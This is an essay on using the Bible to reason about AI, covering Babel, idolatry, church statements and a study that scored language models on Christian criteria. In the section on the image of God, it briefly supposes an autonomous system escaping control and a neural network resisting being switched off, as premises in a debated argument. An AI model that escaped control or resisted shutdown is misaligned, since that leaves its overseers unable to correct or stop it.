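The Bible never mentions computers, but believers have used it to argue about unemployment, robot priests and human extinction, and many of them think it is adequate for the task. *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, a June 2023 resolution of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, declares that God's word is "more than sufficient" for any ethical challenge AI may pose. This could be true in a limited sense. Scripture could provide standards for judging any use of AI, including uses its writers could not have imagined, without telling people how much AI to build.

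### Four ways of reasoning from an ancient text

The simplest method is to find a command that already covers the case. Exodus 20:16 forbids false witness, so a man who clones his neighbour's voice to fake a confession breaks the commandment just as he would by lying in court. *Image and Artifact*, an unsigned Protestant statement on AI from 2026, applies the verse to forged faces, voices and events. The tool makes no difference, because the command is about deceiving people. But someone still has to decide which cases it covers. A film studio that recreates a dead actor with his family's consent, and tells the audience, may use the same software without deceiving anyone.

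Believers can also start from a general principle, such as loving one's neighbour as oneself (Leviticus 19:18). The principle applies to every decision about AI but settles few of them. Suppose a council is considering software that flags children who may be at risk of abuse. Using it would rescue some children but throw suspicion on some innocent parents. The children and the parents are all neighbours, so the principle alone doesn't settle whether the council should use it.

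A principle can outweigh an explicit command, as Christians learned from the American dispute over slavery. Slaveholders had the more explicit verses, including Leviticus 25:44–46, which lets Israelites buy foreign slaves, and Ephesians 6:5, which tells slaves to obey. Their opponents relied more on the love of neighbour and on the story of God freeing Israel from Egypt. Almost all Christians now think the opponents were right.

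Reasoning from a story, as the abolitionists did with the exodus, means arguing by analogy. The argument works only if the present case resembles the story in the way that matters, and people often disagree about which way that is.

Finally, scripture can form people's character so that they judge well when no verse applies. Paul tells the Romans to let God renew their minds so that they can discern his will (12:2). *The Work of Our Hands*, a guide for churches from the Southern Baptists' ethics commission (ERLC), takes this approach to pastors who have a second job and want AI to write their sermons. No verse specifies who must draft a sermon, but *The Work of Our Hands* argues that preparing one changes the preacher as well as informing the congregation. He should therefore not hand that work over, it concludes, although he may use AI as an aid once he has studied the passage himself.

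This is sensible advice, but a serious Protestant could advise otherwise. In 1547 the Church of England issued a book of sermons for its clergy to read aloud, because it did not trust many of them to preach. The reformers also cared about forming Christians, and thought congregations would learn more from a good borrowed sermon than from a bad original one. Lifelong readers of the Bible can still judge differently, and appealing to character offers no way to decide between them.

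### From the image of God to "do not build this"

Religious statements about AI often begin with the belief that God made humans in his image. Suppose a company plans to train a system that could do its own engineers' jobs and act for months without supervision. A Christian on the staff says that the company must not build it, because God made humans in his image (Genesis 1:27). To get from that belief to her conclusion, she needs roughly these further premises:

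1. Everyone alive today has the image, whatever he or she can do. (Interpretation of scripture)
2. Because people have the image, it is wrong to kill them without a very strong justification. (Moral)
3. It is also wrong to expose them to a serious risk of death without a good enough reason. (Moral)
4. The system might escape control and kill a great many people. (Factual)
5. The company cannot make this risk small by testing the system, restricting it or keeping the ability to switch it off. (Factual)
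6. Less dangerous tools could provide most of the same benefits, such as new medicines. (Factual)
7. The remaining benefits do not justify the remaining risk. (Moral)
8. If this company holds back, people will not be in just as much danger from somebody else's system. (Factual)

Scripture helps a good deal with the early steps of the argument. Genesis 9:6 links the ban on killing to the image of God. Deuteronomy 22:8 supports the premise about risk. It requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the flat roof, so that he isn't guilty of bloodshed if someone falls. But the verse still allows people to build houses if they build them safely, so it gives the engineer a case against the system only if nobody knows how to make the system safe.

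Scripture cannot settle the factual premises that AI researchers argue about, such as whether a neural network will resist being switched off. Two people may believe in Genesis equally firmly, yet one may put the chance of disaster at one in a billion and the other much higher.

She could avoid the premise about rival companies by arguing that it is wrong to endanger people even if someone else will do so anyway. Paul rejects doing evil so that good may come (Romans 3:8). This argument would replace a factual premise with a moral one, but the colleague could reply that running a small risk to prevent a larger one isn't evil.

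The argument depends little on the belief that humans are made in the image of God. An atheist who thinks it wrong to kill people, however limited their abilities, could start from that view and accept everything else on the list. The belief gives the engineer a reason why killing is wrong, and perhaps the courage to say so at work, but it doesn't affect how dangerous the system is.

The same belief can also lead to the opposite conclusion. In the 2019 evangelical statement of principles, which the ERLC reprints in its guide, the signatories begin by affirming that God made people in his image and that human creativity should reflect his. In the next article they conclude that people "should develop and harness technology" to relieve suffering, citing the story of the craftsman Bezalel. The colleague who expects the system to be safe could add that it would help cure cancer, and tell the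 company to go ahead.

### Babel and Nehemiah

In Genesis 11:1–9, everyone on earth speaks one language. People settle on a plain in Babylonia, learn to bake bricks and start building a city and a tower with its top in the heavens. They want to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered over the earth. God sees that nothing they plan will now be impossible for them, so he confuses their language and scatters them, and they stop building the city.

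In paragraphs 7 to 10 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV reads this as a story about pride and uniformity. He contrasts it with the book of Nehemiah, in which a Jewish official at the Persian court returns to Jerusalem to rebuild its ruined walls. Each group repairs its own stretch, often in front of its members' houses (Nehemiah 3), and Nehemiah makes the rich stop exploiting the poor with loans (5:1–13). So Leo isn't against building. In a message that the Order of the Holy Sepulchre quotes, he writes that AI can be "a construction site of history" if technical progress comes to serve human life, and he tells his readers not to fear it.

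The builders' wish to make a name for themselves supports Leo's reading. But they also say they are afraid of being scattered, and God had told humans to fill the earth (Genesis 1:28 and 9:1). The medieval French rabbi Rashbam thought their offence was refusing to spread out. The biblical scholar Theodore Hiebert went further in 2007, arguing that the story is about the origin of the world's different cultures rather than pride or punishment, and that God wanted there to be many of them.

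Other scholars think the story is mainly about imperial power. Babel is the Hebrew name for Babylon, whose armies destroyed Jerusalem in the sixth century BC. In 1990 Christoph Uehlinger connected the "one language" with Assyrian kings, who boasted of making conquered peoples speak with one mouth, and the unfinished city with the new capital of Sargon II, who died in 705 BC soon after moving there. In an old Jewish legend with a similar theme, nobody took any notice when a man fell from the tower, but the builders sat down and wept when a brick fell. This reading is harder to support because Genesis 11 mentions no king or forced labour, although the previous chapter makes Babel part of Nimrod's kingdom (10:8–10).

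These readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same policy. Suppose governments propose an international authority that could stop any company from training a dangerous AI system. If the Babel story is about pride, a Christian might welcome the authority because it would restrain people who want to make a name for themselves by building something superhuman. If the story is about refusing to spread out, the authority might resemble the tower, since it would impose one policy on the whole earth. Peter Thiel could cite this reading. If the story is about empire, much depends on who would control the authority and whether a few AI companies already resemble Babylon more than the authority would.

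Scripture can also support opposing views on smaller questions. Translation software partly undoes God's confusion of languages at Babel, which could seem defiant. It could also seem like Pentecost, when visitors from many countries heard the apostles in their own languages (Acts 2:5–11). *Image and Artifact* compares the Tower of Babel to the hope of uploading minds and merging with machines.

The story of Nehemiah is no easier to apply. His builders worked with swords at their sides because they had hostile neighbours (4:16–18), and a company racing to build AI before a rival country does could claim to be following their example. Nehemiah also beat and pulled out the hair of men who had married foreign women (13:25), and Leo presumably does not want readers to imitate that. Anyone who argues from the story has to choose which parts to apply, and needs a reason that doesn't come from the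 story alone. Leo's reason seems to be his belief that people should take part in decisions that shape their lives. It is a good reason, but readers who did not already hold that belief might not find it in Nehemiah's list of wall repairs.

### Whether AI can become an idol

The ban on idols may seem to apply more directly to machines than any other command. God forbids the Israelites to have other gods or bow down to images (Exodus 20:3–5). Isaiah mocks a carpenter who cuts down a tree, cooks his dinner over half of it and prays to an idol made from the rest (44:14–17).

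Psalm 115 ridicules idols for having mouths that do not speak. This mockery fits AI badly, because AI can do things for its users that a block of wood cannot. *Antiqua et Nova*, issued by two Vatican departments, quotes the psalm and argues that AI may be more seductive than the old idols because it does speak, or at least seems to. It adds that people who turn to AI as something greater than themselves end up worshipping humanity, since humans built it and it learned from what humans wrote.

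Relying on a machine isn't idolatry, since that would make taking a lift idolatrous. The charge is more plausible against someone who lets a chatbot decide what is right and wrong, or who hopes AI will save him from death. Jeremiah also condemned people who burned their children as offerings to Baal (19:5). A developer who accepted a large chance of killing everyone so that a greater mind could exist would be uncomfortably close to them. He might answer that he doesn't worship this mind and only thinks its existence would be worth more than ours. That might clear him of idolatry, but it wouldn't excuse his willingness to kill.

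A charge of idolatry can be fair even if it was right to make the object, because people may start to worship it later. In Numbers 21:8–9 God tells Moses to make a bronze serpent, so that people with snakebites can look at it and live. Centuries later the Israelites were burning incense to it, and King Hezekiah broke it in pieces (2 Kings 18:4). Similarly, a Christian could approve of a medical chatbot but want to withdraw it if patients began to obey it without question.

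The psalm adds that those who make idols, and those who trust in them, become like them. Applied to AI, this could simply mean that people who let a machine do their thinking get worse at thinking. The warning is worth taking seriously, but psychologists would have to find out whether it is true, and for which uses.

### Protestant articles and Catholic discernment

According to Christianity Today, about 65 evangelical leaders initially endorsed the 2019 statement, including the president of the Southern Baptist Convention and the theologians Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw. In each of its twelve articles, the signatories affirm some things, deny others and list biblical references. *Image and Artifact* has 24 articles in the same format. *What Hath Silicon Valley to Do with Jerusalem?* (2026), the blog post that introduced *Image and Artifact*, traces the format to three documents on the Bible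 that a council of conservative Protestants issued in Chicago between 1978 and 1986.

Readers can easily check the 2019 statement's claims against the passages it cites. In Article 11, for example, the signatories declare that nobody should ever delegate governing authority to AI, because God has granted it "to human beings alone". One of the passages they cite is Romans 13:1–7, where Paul tells Christians to obey the authorities because God appointed them. Every ruler Paul knew of was human, so he had no reason to address whether rulers must be human. The signatories may be right about AI, but "alone" is their addition, and they need a separate argument for it.

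A verse can count against the claim it is cited to support. *Image and Artifact* cites 1 Corinthians 2:11 for the view that a machine's apparent understanding is no evidence that it has a mind. In that verse, Paul asks who knows a person's thoughts except the person's own spirit. If outsiders cannot see into another mind, they should be cautious about claiming either that a machine has one or that it doesn't.

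Protestants who write such articles also use sources outside the Bible. In its article on medicine, the 2019 statement endorses beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, the standard list in secular medical ethics, which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made famous in a 1979 textbook. The statement says that these principles are consistent with loving one's neighbour, but many other lists would be too. Its article on war relies on just-war theory, which Christians developed over centuries after the New Testament. This shows that even people who treat scripture as the final authority need other sources in practice, though it doesn't discredit the statement.

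The Southern Baptist Convention used verses more sparingly in its 2023 resolution. It cites several on what humans are and whom they should love, and one on resisting the patterns of this world, but none in the clauses that ask leaders to develop and regulate AI with the utmost care. That is probably wise, since nobody could derive an AI law from biblical law. None of the eleven resolutions that Southern Baptists adopted in June 2026 is about AI, to judge by Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026). One comes close, by insisting that digital tools cannot replace the personal ministry of pastors and church members. The draft in the Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) supports this with 2 John 12, whose writer uses paper and ink but says he would rather save the much he has left to say for a visit, when they can talk face to face. The verse is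 well chosen, because he thought a technology of his day was a poor substitute for a visit.

Leo XIV describes a different Catholic method in paragraphs 23 to 27 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he presents the Church's social teaching as a discernment that people carry out together, not a handbook of ready answers. A Catholic deciding whether a hospital should buy an AI system would therefore ask doctors, patients and engineers what it does, then judge their answers in the light of scripture and earlier teaching. This makes the need for facts explicit, whereas a list of verses can hide it, but it also makes the result harder to check. If a bishop says he has discerned that the hospital should buy the system, a critic cannot simply look up a reference, and may wonder whether the people who would lose their jobs took part in the discernment.

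The two methods differ less than their advocates sometimes suggest. *Image and Artifact* calls God's word "wholly sufficient" for governing the use of every instrument, but its preface leaves some questions to "the engineer, the legislator, or the magistrate". Leo, meanwhile, wouldn't open some teachings to discussion, such as the equal dignity of every person. Protestants and Catholics both treat the early steps of the engineer's argument as fixed and need other people's knowledge for the later ones.

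### Marking AI models by a Christian standard

An attempt to score AI models on how Christian they are clearly shows the gap between a biblical principle and a practical decision. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models that were current in December 2025. Its four main authors work for Gloo, an American company that supplies technology to churches.

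Skytland and colleagues asked each language model 807 questions about faith, meaning, happiness, relationships, health, character and finances. Some questions had right answers, while 57 per cent called for judgement. Each model answered every question once, with no follow-up. Another language model, playing an expert in the relevant area, then marked the answers out of 100. The team did this with two sets of criteria, one meant to suit people of many beliefs and the other specifically Christian, and compared the scores.

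Every model scored lower on the Christian criteria. The average fell from 78 to 61, and individual models dropped by 10 to 22 points. Scores fell most for faith, from 79 to 48, and least for health, from 80 to 75. A version of Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest Christian score, at 70.

One question came from someone struggling to forgive a close friend who had hurt them. A typical model replied that forgiveness could help the person heal, and suggested keeping a journal or seeing a therapist. This answer lost marks under the Christian criteria because it treated forgiveness as a way to feel better. A high-scoring answer quoted Ephesians 4:32, on forgiving others as God has forgiven us, and suggested prayer and talking to a pastor.

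Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models are not neutral. They argue that the models avoid claims about God, put individual choice first and talk like therapists, and that people who consult them every day may gradually come to think the same way. The evidence supports their claims about the models. Discussing forgiveness only as self-care, for example, implies a position on what forgiveness is for. But, as they acknowledge, they measured only the models' answers, so the study doesn't show that anyone's beliefs have changed.

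The size of the drop also depends on decisions that scripture does not settle. The person with the unkind friend had not mentioned being a Christian. Some Christians would think it right to quote Paul to a stranger anyway, and others would first ask what the stranger believed. Neither the parable of the good Samaritan (Luke 10:30–35) nor the Hebrew book of Esther mentions God, so a text can be thoroughly biblical without the references that the markers rewarded.

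The seven areas of life come largely from a Harvard measure of wellbeing. The researchers combined scores using a geometric mean, which falls below the ordinary average when scores are uneven. Scores of 90 and 40 have an ordinary average of 65 but a geometric mean of 60. They justify this theologically by saying that people flourish only if the different parts of their lives fit together. That is a respectable view, but someone who started from Jesus's blessing of the poor, the hungry and the persecuted (Luke 6:20–23) might give faith much more weight than finances.

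They also had to decide what counts as Christian, so they relied on beliefs that the major traditions share and avoided disputes between denominations. This was fair, but it left out many of the questions on which believers most want advice, such as whether a divorced woman may remarry, where a Catholic and a Baptist would want different answers.

Skytland and colleagues ask readers to treat the scores as comparisons, not verdicts, and report that models can write explicitly Christian answers when asked. A church could still learn from the results that its members should say what they believe before they ask a chatbot for moral advice. But the 17-point figure measures how far the models are from one team's criteria, and another team of equally devout Christians could have produced a different figure.

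### What remains firm

Scripture supports some conclusions about AI with few added premises and in quite different kinds of passages. Catholics and Southern Baptists both affirm one of them, that a person's worth doesn't depend on ability. It follows almost directly that a machine becoming more useful than people doesn't justify killing them or leaving them to die.

Scripture clearly establishes a duty to protect the poor. The law requires farmers to leave the edges of their fields for the poor to harvest (Leviticus 19:9–10), and Amos condemns merchants who cheat the poor (8:4–6). A Christian who automates an office therefore has some responsibility for the staff who lose their jobs. Scripture doesn't settle whether they need retraining, a pension or a share in the company, and economists may answer that question better than theologians.

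Scripture is also consistent about responsibility. When Moses asks Aaron about the golden calf, Aaron blames the people and says they gave him their gold, "and I threw it into the fire, and out came this calf" (Exodus 32:24). Earlier in the chapter, he had shaped it himself with a tool. AI developers are often surprised by what they produce, so they have a better excuse than Aaron did, at least until they have been warned. Exodus 21 similarly holds the owner of a dangerous ox responsible for a death it causes if he had been warned about it.
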